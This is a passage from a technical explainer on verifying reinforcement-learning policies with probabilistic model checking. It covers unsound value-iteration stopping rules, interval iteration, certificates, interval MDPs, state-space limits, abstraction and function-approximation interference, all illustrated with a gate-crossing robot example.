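where F stands for "finally", meaning at some point in the run. F≤2 means within two steps, and "A U B" means that A holds until B does. A few properties of the robot show how they differ:

| Property, from Start | Probability under "fast" | Probability under "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| P<0.005 [ F "crash" ] | 0.0104, fails | 0.0011, holds |
| P<0.005 [ F≤2 "crash" ] | 0.0090, fails | 0.0009, holds |
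| P≥0.99 [ not "crash" U "goal" ] | 0.9896, fails | 0.9989, holds |
| P≥0.85 [ F≤2 "goal" ] | 0.855, holds | 0.810, fails |

A robot that waits at the gate forever would satisfy the first two properties but fail the last two, so a specification normally needs properties of both kinds.

A model checker can also compute the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy can achieve, written Pmax=? and Pmin=?, without being given a policy. For the robot, the highest and lowest crash probabilities are 0.0104 and 0.0011. If the highest is below the allowed limit, every policy meets it and the table does not need to be checked. If the lowest is above the limit, no policy can meet it, so more training will not help.

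*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the workflow on a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A short Python program encodes the rules, and the software uses the forward search described above to build a model of about 22,500 states from it. Storm then computes that the best policy wins with probability 0.6314 and returns this policy as a list of states and actions.

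Volk and colleagues also apply this policy to the MDP and check how likely the induced chain is to collect all the cherries before the raven arrives, a goal the policy was not designed for. The probability is 0.77, against 0.91 for the policy that is best at collecting cherries. The same two steps work for a learner's table, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the policy came from.

### Why the usual stopping rule is unsound

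Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but for large models PRISM and Storm use some form of value iteration by default, according to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018). For a crash probability, the sweeps begin with 1 at Crash and 0 everywhere else. After n sweeps, the entry for a state is the probability of crashing from there within n steps, so the entries approach the correct values from below. The sweeps usually stop when one of them changes no entry by more than a chosen tolerance.

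This rule can stop far too early. For example, a state might repeat with probability 0.9999 and otherwise lead to Goal or Crash, each with probability 0.00005. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the true crash probability is 0.5. The first sweep raises the state's entry from 0 to 0.00005. This change is below a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, so the program stops and returns a crash probability of 0.00005.

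A smaller tolerance reduces the error but doesn't make the stopping rule reliable. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the program stops after about 39,000 sweeps at 0.49, still off by 10,000 times the tolerance. The rule is also unreliable when the change is measured relative to the entry's size. With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the program stops after about 6,900 sweeps at 0.25. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, point out that for any tolerance, there are models where the result is arbitrarily far off. For a safety check, the error is also in the worse direction, because it makes the system look safer than it is.

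With discounted returns, the same kind of rule is sound. Each sweep multiplies the distance to the correct values by at most γ, so the size of the last change limits how much the values can still change. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), if the last sweep changed no entry by more than ε, the resulting policy is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of optimal in every state. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.02. A crash probability is not discounted, because a late crash counts as much as an early one, so γ = 1 and the limit is infinite.

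*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that popular model checkers had no sound rule for stopping value iteration until about a decade ago. A safe number of sweeps was known in theory, but it grows exponentially with the size of the model and is far more than most models need. The problem may have gone unnoticed for so long because value iteration usually came close enough in practice.

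### Interval iteration

Two groups independently found the remedy, interval iteration, in 2014. The program runs value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. The second run begins with 0 at Goal and 1 everywhere else, as if every undecided run would crash. Since every sweep preserves both bounds, the correct value always lies between them, and the program stops when they are close enough together. The bounds for the robot at Start develop as follows:

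| Sweep | "Fast", lower | "Fast", upper | "Slow", lower | "Slow", upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0090 | 0.1450 | 0.0009 | 0.1900 |
| 4 | 0.0103 | 0.0202 | 0.0011 | 0.0287 |
| 6 | 0.0104 | 0.0110 | 0.0011 | 0.0048 |

The engineer doesn't need the exact value to compare the result with a limit of 0.005. "Fast" fails after two sweeps, when its lower bound is above the limit, and "slow" passes after six, when its upper bound is below it. In the example with the repeating state, the first sweep gives bounds of 0.00005 and 0.99995, and this wide gap shows that the calculation has barely begun. The bounds come within 10⁻⁴ of each other after about 92,000 sweeps.

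The two runs do not always meet. Suppose a model checker computes the highest crash probability over all policies, and the robot can wait at Gate. The upper bound there starts at 1, and because waiting leads back to Gate, the highest value is still 1 after every sweep. This loop is an end component, a set of states and actions in which the system can remain forever. Brázdil and colleagues identify end components as the only reason the bounds may fail to meet. A program can find them by graph search and merge each into a single state without the loop, after which interval iteration converges.

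Later methods need fewer sweeps on many models. *Sound Value Iteration* also tracks the probability that the run is still undecided. In the repeating state, one sweep gives a probability of 0.00005 for a crash and 0.9999 for no decision. Crashes make up half of the remaining 0.0001, and every later step has the same probabilities, so the method gets 0.5 immediately. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests the guess with further sweeps. In the same example, the guess might be 0.00015. The next sweep gives 0.0002. Because the number rose instead of falling, the program rejects the guess and continues with a stricter tolerance.

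A sound method can still be implemented incorrectly. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode of sound value iteration has a subtle omission that affects one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. They also report that interval iteration for expected rewards in another model checker, mcsta, never finishes on some inputs. Rounding can cause errors too, because a computer stores probabilities with limited precision and may round an upper bound to just below the correct value.

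The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked a proof for one version of interval iteration, from the mathematics of MDPs down to low-level code. The code rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so both remain valid. On 49 benchmark problems with between one million and 100 million states, the verified code ran about as fast as mcsta's unverified versions. The proof for the code shows that the bounds are correct, but not that they converge when values are rounded. They did converge on all 49 problems. The parts of mcsta that read the model and merge end components remained unverified.

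### Certificates

An engineer can check a model checker's result without verifying the whole model checker if the result comes with a certificate. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) have Storm return such a certificate. For an upper bound on a crash probability, the certificate is one number x(s) for each state s. A separate checker sweeps once over these numbers, and if none of them rises, each is a valid upper bound on the crash probability from its state.

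For the robot going slowly, a certificate could assign 0.002 to Start and Gate, 0 to Goal and 1 to Crash. A sweep gives 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.002 for Start and 0.001 + 0.099 × 0.002 ≈ 0.0012 for Gate. Neither number has risen, so however the 0.002 was found, the crash probability is at most 0.002, which is below the limit.

This works because the number attached to the robot's current state never rises on average during a run. The average starts at 0.002, and each run that crashes contributes 1 to it, so at most 0.2% of runs can crash. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) applies such certificates to models whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters.

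Certifying a lower bound is harder, because it is not enough to require that no number falls in a sweep. A robot that waits at the gate forever never crashes, yet a value of 1 at Gate passes this test. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number for each state, a rank, which limits the distance to Crash. Crash has rank 0. Any other state with a finite rank must have a possible next state whose rank is at least one lower, and only states with a finite rank may have a positive lower bound. For "fast", a lower bound of 0.01 at both Start and Gate passes with ranks of 2 and 1, which proves that "fast" violates the limit. For the waiting robot, Gate cannot have a finite rank because its only next state is Gate itself, so the value of 1 is rejected.

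Chatterjee and colleagues had Storm compute certificates for 447 benchmark problems and check them with exact fractions. Storm solved and certified 396. Checking certificates during development helped them find bugs in their own additions to Storm. Standard interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because of rounding errors. Rounding in a safe direction and damping the sweeps made many more of them valid, and interval iteration then typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long as without certificates. For more assurance, an engineer can pass the certificates to a separate checker, which Chatterjee and colleagues verified in Isabelle/HOL. Adding it to exact policy iteration roughly doubled the running time, and some problems then ran out of time or memory. The proof doesn't cover the translation from the engineer's description to the finite model, so a mistake there would lead to a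 valid certificate for the wrong chain.

Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, extend certificates to combinations of requirements, including ones about what happens infinitely often in an endless run. They also compute witnesses, small parts of a model that are enough to establish a result. For "fast", the steps from Start to Gate and from Gate to Crash already have a combined probability of 0.009, so an engineer can see the violation without checking the rest of the model. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) studies certificates for games with two opposing players.

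### When the probabilities are estimates

So far the engineer has known the transition probabilities exactly. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) calls this requirement unrealistic in many real-world settings, and a reinforcement learner's model has only estimates from a limited number of tries. Suppose the engineer estimates from data that the crash probability of "fast" lies between 0.005 and 0.02. Ten crashes in a thousand tries would give an interval of about this width at 95% confidence. If the probability of returning to Start stays at 0.04, the crash probability of a whole run lies between 0.005/0.96 = 0.0052 and 0.02/0.96 = 0.0208.

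"Fast" therefore fails the limit of 0.005 and would meet a limit of 0.03, wherever in the interval the true value lies. If the limit were 0.01, the engineer would have to collect more data to tell whether "Fast" meets it.

An interval MDP is a model of this kind, with a lower and an upper bound for every transition probability. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes its worst case as a contest between the policy and an imagined opponent called "nature". After each action, nature picks probabilities for the next states that lie within the bounds and add up to 1.

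In each sweep, the program can find the worst-case probabilities for a given action by giving every next state its lower bound, then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper bounds. For "fast", the lower bounds are 0.94 for Goal, 0.04 for Start and 0.005 for Crash, which leaves 0.015. Crash is the most dangerous state, so it receives all of the remainder, which brings it to its upper bound of 0.02. Value iteration otherwise proceeds as before and still needs a sound stopping rule. Checking PCTL properties of interval MDPs takes time polynomial in the size of the model, as *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports from earlier work.

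Nature may pick different probabilities at every visit, while the real gate presumably has one fixed crash probability that the engineer doesn't know. Volk and colleagues note that both assumptions give the same result for the probability of eventually reaching a state. They also show that small uncertainties can have a large effect. In their orchard game, letting the probability of each die face vary by 1/36 around 1/6 lowered the best winning probability from 0.63 to 0.43 in the worst case and raised it to 0.80 in the best case.

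Bahmani and colleagues emphasise the difference between a lower bound of zero and a very small positive one. Suppose the engineer knows only that the robot gets from Start to Gate with a probability between 0 and 0.9. In the worst case, the probability is 0 at every step, so the guaranteed probability of ever reaching Goal is 0. If the lower bound is 0.001, the robot is certain to reach the gate eventually, even in the worst case. So if an engineer has seen a transition happen, her method for computing intervals should not round that transition's lower bound down to zero.

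He and Parker extend worst-case analysis to situations where several agents choose their actions at the same time, and have built it into PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for games.

### What confidence the result carries

An interval computed from data can miss the true value, which makes the result of the check unreliable. The final statement therefore contains two probabilities. If the engineer reports "with 95% confidence, the crash probability is below 0.005", the 0.005 refers to future runs of the robot and the 95% refers to her data. If she repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, at most 5% of the repetitions would produce any interval that misses its true value.

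If the chance of returning to Start is known to be 0.099, "slow" meets the limit only if its crash probability at the gate is below 0.005 × 0.901, or about 0.0045. By the rule of three, about 670 tries without a crash would establish this with 95% confidence. The true crash rate of "slow" is one in a thousand tries, so it has only a 51% chance of getting through 670 without a crash. If it crashes, she needs more tries to reach the same conclusion, even though the policy is safe enough.

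In a larger model, all the intervals have to be right at once. Keeping 95% confidence overall with 50,000 intervals raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 14, so a transition that needed 670 clean tries now needs about 3,100. Bahmani and colleagues derive probabilistic guarantees of this general kind for interval models learned from samples.

The engineer could also run the finished policy from Start many times, without a model. By the rule of three, 600 runs without a crash would show with 95% confidence that its crash probability is below 0.005. Brázdil and colleagues call such results "probably approximately correct", meaning that they are close to the truth with high probability but always carry a small chance of a large error. Unlike the interval model, these runs apply only to one policy and one starting state. They also have to finish, and in the state that repeats with probability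 0.9999, about 90% of runs would still be undecided after 1,000 steps. Counting those runs as safe would repeat the mistake of the unsound stopping rule.

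## How large a state space can be checked exhaustively?

Running a policy 600 times takes about the same amount of computation whether the environment has four states or four billion. An exhaustive check, however, does some work for every state, so the computation it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of states, which rises quickly as the description of the environment gets more detailed.

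### Growth with the number of variables

Most states combine several quantities, such as a position, a speed and a battery level. Suppose an engineer describes the state with d variables and allows k values for each. Each of the k values of the first variable can occur with each of the k values of the second, which makes k² combinations, and every further variable multiplies the total by k again:

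number of states = k^d

The figures in the next table are for k = 20, a Q-table with five actions and four bytes per entry, and a computer that checks a billion states per second.

| Variables | States | Size of the Q-table | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160,000 | 3.2 MB | under a millisecond |
| 7 | 1.28 × 10⁹ | 25.6 GB | 1.3 seconds |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 205 TB | 2.8 hours |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 82,000 TB | 47 days |
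| 16 | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 13 billion TB | about 20,000 years |

Memory limits exhaustive checking before time does. With seven variables, the pass takes about a second, but the table no longer fits in the memory of most laptops. A robot arm with six joints has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. A greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels, the size to which DQN shrinks each Atari frame, has 7,056 variables with 256 values each, which gives about 10^16,992 possible images.

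Faster hardware adds only a few variables to what can be checked exhaustively. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (2025) cites speed-ups of hundreds of times from exploring a model's states on graphics processors instead of ordinary ones. If each variable has 20 possible values, a speed-up of that size allows about two more variables in the same time, since 20² is 400.

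The orchard game of Volk and colleagues grows in the same way. A small version, with two trees of two fruits each and a raven two steps away, has 90 states. The full game, with four trees of four fruits each, has 22,500. The number of combinations of remaining fruit alone rises from 3² = 9 to 5⁴ = 625.

To calculate a crash probability, the engineer also needs the transitions, which can take far more space than the policy. In *Inside madupite*, Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues (2025) test their solver on a model with 100,000 states and 100 actions. Although they limit the number of next states for each state-action pair, the model contains 1.5 billion non-zero probabilities. If every state could follow every other, a model with only 10,000 states and 100 actions would have ten billion probabilities, or 80 GB at eight bytes each.

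### What model checkers have managed

The practical limit depends on the method and the model. According to Brázdil and colleagues, linear programming, which gives exact answers, often performs worse than other methods beyond a few thousand states. They put the limit for value iteration at a few million states, where programs run out of time or memory. The limit of a few million is a rule of thumb, because an earlier version of their work, *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014), reported that PRISM finished a model of 26.6 million states in about four minutes. The verified code of Kohlen and colleagues, described in the previous section, handled models of up to 100 million states.

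Larger models need more than one computer's main memory. Gargiani and colleagues' solver, madupite, spreads the model over a cluster and computes optimal policies for MDPs with millions of states. They estimate that 95% of its work can run in parallel. The remaining 5% has to run in sequence, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 20 however many machines the cluster has.

Hartmanns and Hermanns (2015), in *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage*, store the states on hard disks instead of in memory. Their program divides the states into partitions, loads one at a time, and runs value iteration on it before moving to the next. It reads and writes each file sequentially because disks are slow at random access. They analysed models of up to 3.5 billion states this way. For comparison, seven variables with 20 values each give 1.28 billion states.

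Producing a certificate lowers the limit further. In experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues, computing certificates usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually exceeded the time limit for models with more than ten million. Checking a finished certificate was much faster, usually taking under 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states.

### Chess endings and checkers

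Much larger state spaces have been checked exhaustively in board games. A chess endgame tablebase lists every position with up to a certain number of pieces and gives its result under perfect play, which a chess network would only estimate. The program that builds it starts from all the checkmates and works backwards. It labels a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that the opponent wins. Positions still unlabelled at the end are draws.

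The Syzygy tablebases, which Bojun Guo extended to seven pieces in 2018, cover about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions in roughly 18 TB, or less than half a bit per position. They cover about 100,000 times as many states as Hartmanns and Hermanns's largest models.

Chess allows this because it contains no chance. Each position needs only one of a few results, whereas each state of the robot needs a probability that is refined over many sweeps. The program can generate moves from the rules, so it doesn't have to store the transitions. Captures and promotions are irreversible, so it can finish one combination of pieces before starting the next. The result is exact under the rules the program uses. The Syzygy tables, for example, assume that neither side can still castle.

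The whole game of chess is far out of reach, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides in checkers ends in a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, slightly fewer than in the last row of the table above, and the project took about 18 years. The team built an endgame database of all positions with up to ten pieces, about 39 trillion. For the rest of the game, they searched forward from the starting position for lines of play that lead into this database.

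Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the whole effort took about 10¹⁴ calculations, or one for every five million positions. The search could skip positions because proving that a player can avoid losing requires considering every move by the opponent, but only one sufficient reply to each. If both sides always had ten moves and a game lasted 40 turns, the full tree would have 10⁴⁰ lines of play, while the proof would need only 10²⁰.

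Researchers call a game "weakly solved" when they know the result from the starting position and a way of playing that secures it. They call it "strongly solved" when they know the result of every legal position, which tablebases record for chess endings. A program that follows the checkers proof never loses from the starting position, but it may have no stored answer for a position that the proof avoids.

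An engineer makes the same choice when she checks a policy only in the states it can reach from Start. Her result holds as long as every run begins at Start and the model includes everything that can happen during a run. If a worker moves the robot to another corridor, it may be in a state that she hasn't checked.

### Handling sets of states at once

A symbolic method stores a description of a whole set of states and calculates with that description instead of listing the states one by one. The description is usually a binary decision diagram (BDD), a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state variables. To find out whether a state belongs to the set, the program starts at the top, follows the branch for each answer, and ends at "in" or "out". Branches that lead to the same remaining questions share the nodes for those questions, which keeps the diagram small.

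The order in which the diagram tests the bits can decide whether the method works. For example, take the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) states in which two 50-bit numbers are equal. The diagram needs only about 150 nodes if it tests the first bit of each number, then the second bit of each, and so on. If it tests all the bits of the first number before any of the second, it has to distinguish every possible first number, which takes more than 10¹⁵ nodes.

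Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements*, mention that symbolic checkers had analysed systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states. They explain that the size of the binary decision diagrams the checkers use, rather than the number of states, had become the obstacle. They analysed the requirements document for TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They translated the part about the pilot's own aircraft closely, and replaced most of the part about other aircraft with a model that allows nearly any behaviour.

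On TCAS II, searching backwards from the error states usually produced diagrams with hundreds to tens of thousands of nodes. Searching forwards from the initial states could produce diagrams a hundred or more times larger, and the checker never finished computing the full set of reachable states. Chan and colleagues suspect that the forward search had to keep track of many complicated relations between distant parts of the system. Forward search often works better in hardware verification, so it is hard to predict which direction will succeed.

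Diagrams can grow very large on current benchmarks too. *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (2025) uses sets of states whose diagrams have up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) nodes and take up to 320 MiB.

A symbolic check that finishes covers every state, so its guarantee is as strong as that of checking states one by one. It helps less when each state has a different value. A decision diagram can store probabilities in its leaves, but it shares nodes only where values are equal, and learned Q-values rarely are. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) report in *UMB* that probabilistic model checkers now very often store states and transitions individually.

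### Exploring only part of the model

Partial exploration is useful when most states hardly affect the result. Suppose that each time the robot tries going slowly, it has a 0.0001 probability of entering a warehouse with a billion states, and its probability of reaching Goal falls to 0.8999. If no run that entered the warehouse crashed, the crash probability from Start would be 0.001/0.901, or 0.0011. If every such run crashed, it would be 0.0011/0.901, or 0.0012. The engineer can therefore confirm that the robot meets the limit of 0.005 without examining any state in the warehouse.

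Brázdil and colleagues automate this argument. Their program starts with the same bounds as interval iteration but simulates a run from the initial state. At each step it takes the action with the highest upper bound, and it builds new states only when the run reaches them. It then updates the bounds along the path and merges any end components it finds. It stops when the two bounds at the initial state are close enough. These bounds give a guaranteed range for the highest crash probability any policy can have.

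In the 2014 experiments, this method visited about a thousandth of the states on average. It solved the model of 26.6 million states in 2.4 seconds, while PRISM took 250 seconds. The speed depended on how the program chose the next state in simulated runs. When it drew the next state using the model's probabilities, reducing one parameter to 0.0001 increased the time from 11 to 67 seconds, because the runs rarely reached some important states. The time stayed under three seconds when the program instead chose the state with the widest gap between its bounds.

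The method fails on some other models. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) includes models built to make it fail, and reports that Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs, still performed well on them. Even a successful run establishes less than a full check. The range it computes applies only to the chosen initial state, and states off the simulated paths keep bounds of 0 and 1.

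The method also relies on known transition probabilities. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) estimates the bounds from samples instead. For a model with 83,153 states and a true probability of 0.5, the program found a range of 0.497 to 0.503 when given a list of the possible transitions without their probabilities. Without this list, the range was still 0 to 1. Brázdil and colleagues prove that their version for unknown models gives correct bounds with high probability, but concede that its constants make it impractical. For 10 states and 20 actions, it would need about 10²⁶ samples before each update.

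### Merging states

An abstraction is a smaller model in which one state stands for many, sometimes with no loss of relevant information. Suppose a factory has ten identical machines, each of them running, idle or broken. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, but if only the number of machines in each condition matters, 66 states are enough. Under the general rule, called bisimulation, two states may be merged if they have the same labels and every action in either state has a counterpart in the other that reaches each merged group with the same probability.

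How much a model can be reduced depends on how much symmetry it has. In an example from Andriushchenko and colleagues, Storm reduced a model of an attack on Bitcoin from 11,475 states to 7,551, only about a third fewer.

Most abstractions also merge states that differ. Suppose an engineer merges two states, one where the robot crashes with probability 0.001 and one where it crashes with probability 0.019. If she assumes the robot visits both equally often, the merged state gets the average, 0.01. A policy that always goes through the second state then crashes at nearly twice the model's estimated rate. She can avoid this error by giving the merged state the interval from 0.001 to 0.019, which turns the abstraction into an interval MDP. The worst-case result is then valid for both states, but it may be so pessimistic that a safe policy fails the check.

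Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, use an abstraction to restrict a learner before it starts learning. In their main case study, a robot collects flags in a building where cameras watch some of the doorways, and its mission ends if a camera detects it. The robot has to reach the goal with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average. The full problem has 14,976 states. The abstract model treats each room or hall as one place, and combining these places with the flags collected so far gives 448 states.

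An abstract policy determines which room the robot enters next. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁹ such policies, so Mason and colleagues drew 10,000 at random and checked each with PRISM. Fourteen met both requirements. They selected three of these and used Q-learning to find the detailed movements, removing any action that contradicted the abstract policy.

| Restriction on the learner | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward | Training runs |
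|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 4.01 | 20 million |
| Abstract policy A | 0.90 | 2.85 | 100,000 |
| Abstract policy B | 0.81 | 3.62 | 100,000 |
| Abstract policy C | 0.78 | 4.50 | 100,000 |

All three restricted learners met the limit of 0.75, which the unrestricted learner missed. Their results matched the values PRISM had computed for the abstract policies to two decimal places. The learner restricted by policy C also collected more reward than the unrestricted learner, which had not found the best policy after 200 times as many training runs.

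A current model checker could handle 14,976 states in moments. The abstraction was useful here because it let an engineer write down a model without knowing the full problem, from only the floor plan and some figures for the cameras. The guarantee depends on how she chooses those figures. Each doorway has an area in direct view of the camera and a hidden area near the edge. The abstract model uses only the detection probability of the hidden area, so it assumes that the learner will find the safest way through.

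For some doorways, this probability is 0.05 in the hidden area and 0.15 in direct view. A route through two of them succeeds with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90 if the robot keeps to the hidden areas, but 0.85² ≈ 0.72, below the limit, if it crosses both in direct view. Mason and colleagues state that the learner has to reach an optimal policy and that a worse one may break the requirements.

Mason and colleagues' second case study shows a small deviation of this kind. A system prompts a person with dementia during hand-washing and calls a caregiver when prompts don't help. PRISM computed a probability of 0.17 for calling the caregiver under one abstract policy, and the learned policy called with probability 0.18. This was still within the limit of 0.2, and they attribute the difference to incomplete learning. Here the restriction increased the training needed from a million runs to 100 million,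 because it often blocked prompts the learner needed to try.

### Dividing a continuous space

A table for a continuous space requires dividing the space into cells, as in the grid for the electric motor. A uniform grid divides harmless regions as finely as dangerous ones, while adaptive partitioning splits cells only where the detail matters. With six variables, halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 2⁶ = 64. If only 1% of the cells need splitting, the total rises by 63%.

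*Testing and Symbolic Analysis For Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, 2024) uses symbolic execution to derive the cells from the program that simulates the environment. Symbolic execution runs a program with symbols in place of numbers and records the conditions that lead to each branch. For example, a simulator of a braking car might compare the stopping distance, v²/(2b) for speed v and deceleration b, with the distance to an obstacle. Symbolic execution then gives two regions with a curved border, one where the car can stop in time and one where it can't. A grid of rectangles would need many small cells to follow that curve.

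On Ghaffari's test problems, this partitioning improved the learner's success rate by an average of 27% over the baseline, and in most cases it needed over 45% fewer cells. Ghaffari aims to keep policies in tables because tables are easier to explain than neural networks. However, the success rates come from tests, and states in the same cell may differ in how close they are to a crash, even though they all follow the same branches of the simulator.

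### Between the grid points

A check at grid points proves nothing about the points between them without a further assumption. If an engineer checks positions one metre apart, a post 30 cm wide can stand between two of them, and the check will miss the collision.

The usual assumption is the one SafeMDP relied on, a limit L on how fast the quantity of interest can change, known as a Lipschitz condition. If the engineer checks the centre of each cell and the cells have width h in all d variables, no point is farther than h√d/2 from a centre. The value f anywhere in a cell with centre c then satisfies

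f(x) ≤ f(c) + L · h√d / 2

Suppose the only variable is the robot's starting speed, from 0 to 8 metres per second, divided into 20 cells of width 0.4. The highest crash probability at any cell's centre is 0.003, and the crash probability changes by at most 0.009 for each metre per second of speed. Every speed is within 0.2 metres per second of a centre, so the crash probability is at most 0.003 + 0.009 × 0.2 = 0.0048 across the whole range, which is below the limit of 0.005.

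With seven variables, all scaled to the same range, a cell's corners lie farther from its centre. To keep every point within 0.2 of a centre, the engineer has to reduce the cell width to 0.4/√7 ≈ 0.15, which requires 53 cells per variable. The total is then 1.2 × 10¹² cells, about 900 times as many as with 20 per variable. If a policy left only half the margin, the number of cells would grow by a further factor of 2⁷ = 128.

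The values in a table carry a further error, because the entries for one step depend on those for the next. If the optimal values differ by at most e between a cell's centre and the rest of the cell, using one value per cell causes an error of e on the first step, γe on the second, and so on. The total is at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

which is 100e for γ = 0.99. A crash probability has γ = 1, so this argument gives no finite bound for it. One can still bound the error for a fixed number of steps, since n steps contribute at most ne.

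The engineer also has to justify L. Suppose the environment is deterministic, rewards change by at most R per unit of distance, and two nearby states move apart by at most a factor K at each step. The difference in their values is then limited by R + γKR + γ²K²R + …, which gives

L = R / (1 − γK)

This works only if γK is below 1, so with γ = 0.99 the factor K must be less than about 1.01. A balancing pole fails the condition if small differences in its angle grow by more than that factor. A fixed policy can break the assumption even when the physics is smooth, because its action may change abruptly at the border between two cells. Interpolating between stored values, as the aircraft table in a later section does, smooths the values but does not remove these jumps in the action.

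If the engineer cannot justify any value of L, she can treat each cell as a merged state. She then has to bound the transition probabilities over the whole cell, for example from the equations of motion, and solve the resulting interval MDP for the worst case. This covers every point between the grid points. If the cells are too coarse, the bounds on the crash probability are wide, and she can see from them where to divide the cells further.

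## Why does function approximation leave states unexplored?

Dividing a state space into ever smaller cells soon uses up any computer's memory. A fitted function needs memory only for its weights, but it does not make the learner visit more states.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible Go positions at about 10¹⁷². A program that examined a billion positions a second for a hundred years would see about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them, or one in every 3 × 10¹⁵³. Go programs still choose a move in any position a player can reach, so in nearly all positions their policies must infer the move from the tiny share they have seen.

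### Inference from visited states

Function approximation infers the values of unvisited states from examples, so if the inference is sound, a tiny share of the states is enough. With twelve variables of 20 values each, a problem has 4.1 × 10¹⁵ states. If the true value of a state is a weighted sum of the twelve variables plus a constant, the function has 13 weights, and 13 well-chosen, noise-free examples determine the value of every state. A table would need an example for each state. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026) credits neural networks, together with techniques that stabilise their training, with solving many problems that were previously intractable.

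The inference fails where values change in a way the function has not captured. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The player to move loses against perfect play when the heaps are 3, 4 and 7, but can win when they are 3, 4 and 6. Taking one object from any losing position leaves the next player a winning one, so two positions that look almost the same can have opposite values. *Impartial Games* (2022) examines related chess positions in which the winning move depends on parity (whether some number is odd or even). Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, has difficulty finding the winning move in these positions, and the limits of such programs are more pronounced in Nim.

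### How a check can lapse

Shared weights also matter after an engineer has checked a policy. Suppose the robot from the earlier sections uses one weight for going fast at any gate and another for going slow at any gate. With a crash penalty of 100, the weights settle at −2.10 for "fast" and −1.34 for "slow", so the robot goes slow. Its crash probability over a whole run is 0.0011, which is below the limit of 0.005, so the policy passes the check.

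The robot then trains in another corridor, where the gate is wider and going fast always succeeds and earns a reward of −1. Each pass moves the weight for "fast" a tenth of the remaining distance towards −1. After twelve passes the weight is −1.31, which is better than the alternative's −1.34, so the robot now goes fast at both gates. Its crash probability at the original gate has risen to 0.0104, more than twice the limit, although the robot has not returned there since the check.

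An engineer using a table can see which entries an update changed and recheck only those. When states share weights, any update may change the action in any state, so she has to freeze the weights or repeat the whole check after each update.

This effect, called interference, comes from the same sharing that makes generalisation possible. According to Kungurtsev and colleagues, each policy update is guaranteed to improve performance in the tabular setting, but such guarantees are difficult to establish with function approximation. They describe two common remedies. A replay buffer stores past transitions and mixes them into later training, so the robot would keep practising on the original gate. Trust-region methods limit how far each update may change the policy. Both make interference less likely, but neither identifies which unvisited states an update has affected.

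### Learning that diverges

The weights in the gate example approached sensible numbers, but weights can also grow without limit. Suppose two states share a single weight w, and the function estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w. The first state always leads to the second, the second ends the run, and every reward is 0. Both true values are therefore 0, and the function can represent them exactly with w = 0.

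Suppose the learner updates only the first state, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The target is 0.9 × 2w, so

w ← w + 0.1 (1.8w − w) = 1.08w

Every update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 2,200 times its starting value. The learner keeps raising the first state's value towards the second's, but each increase raises the second's value by twice as much. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

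In a table with starting values of 1 and 2, by contrast, the first entry rises to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and stays there. This value is still wrong, because the learner never visits the second state and so never corrects its entry, but the error cannot grow. If the learner also updates the second state, both entries go to 0.

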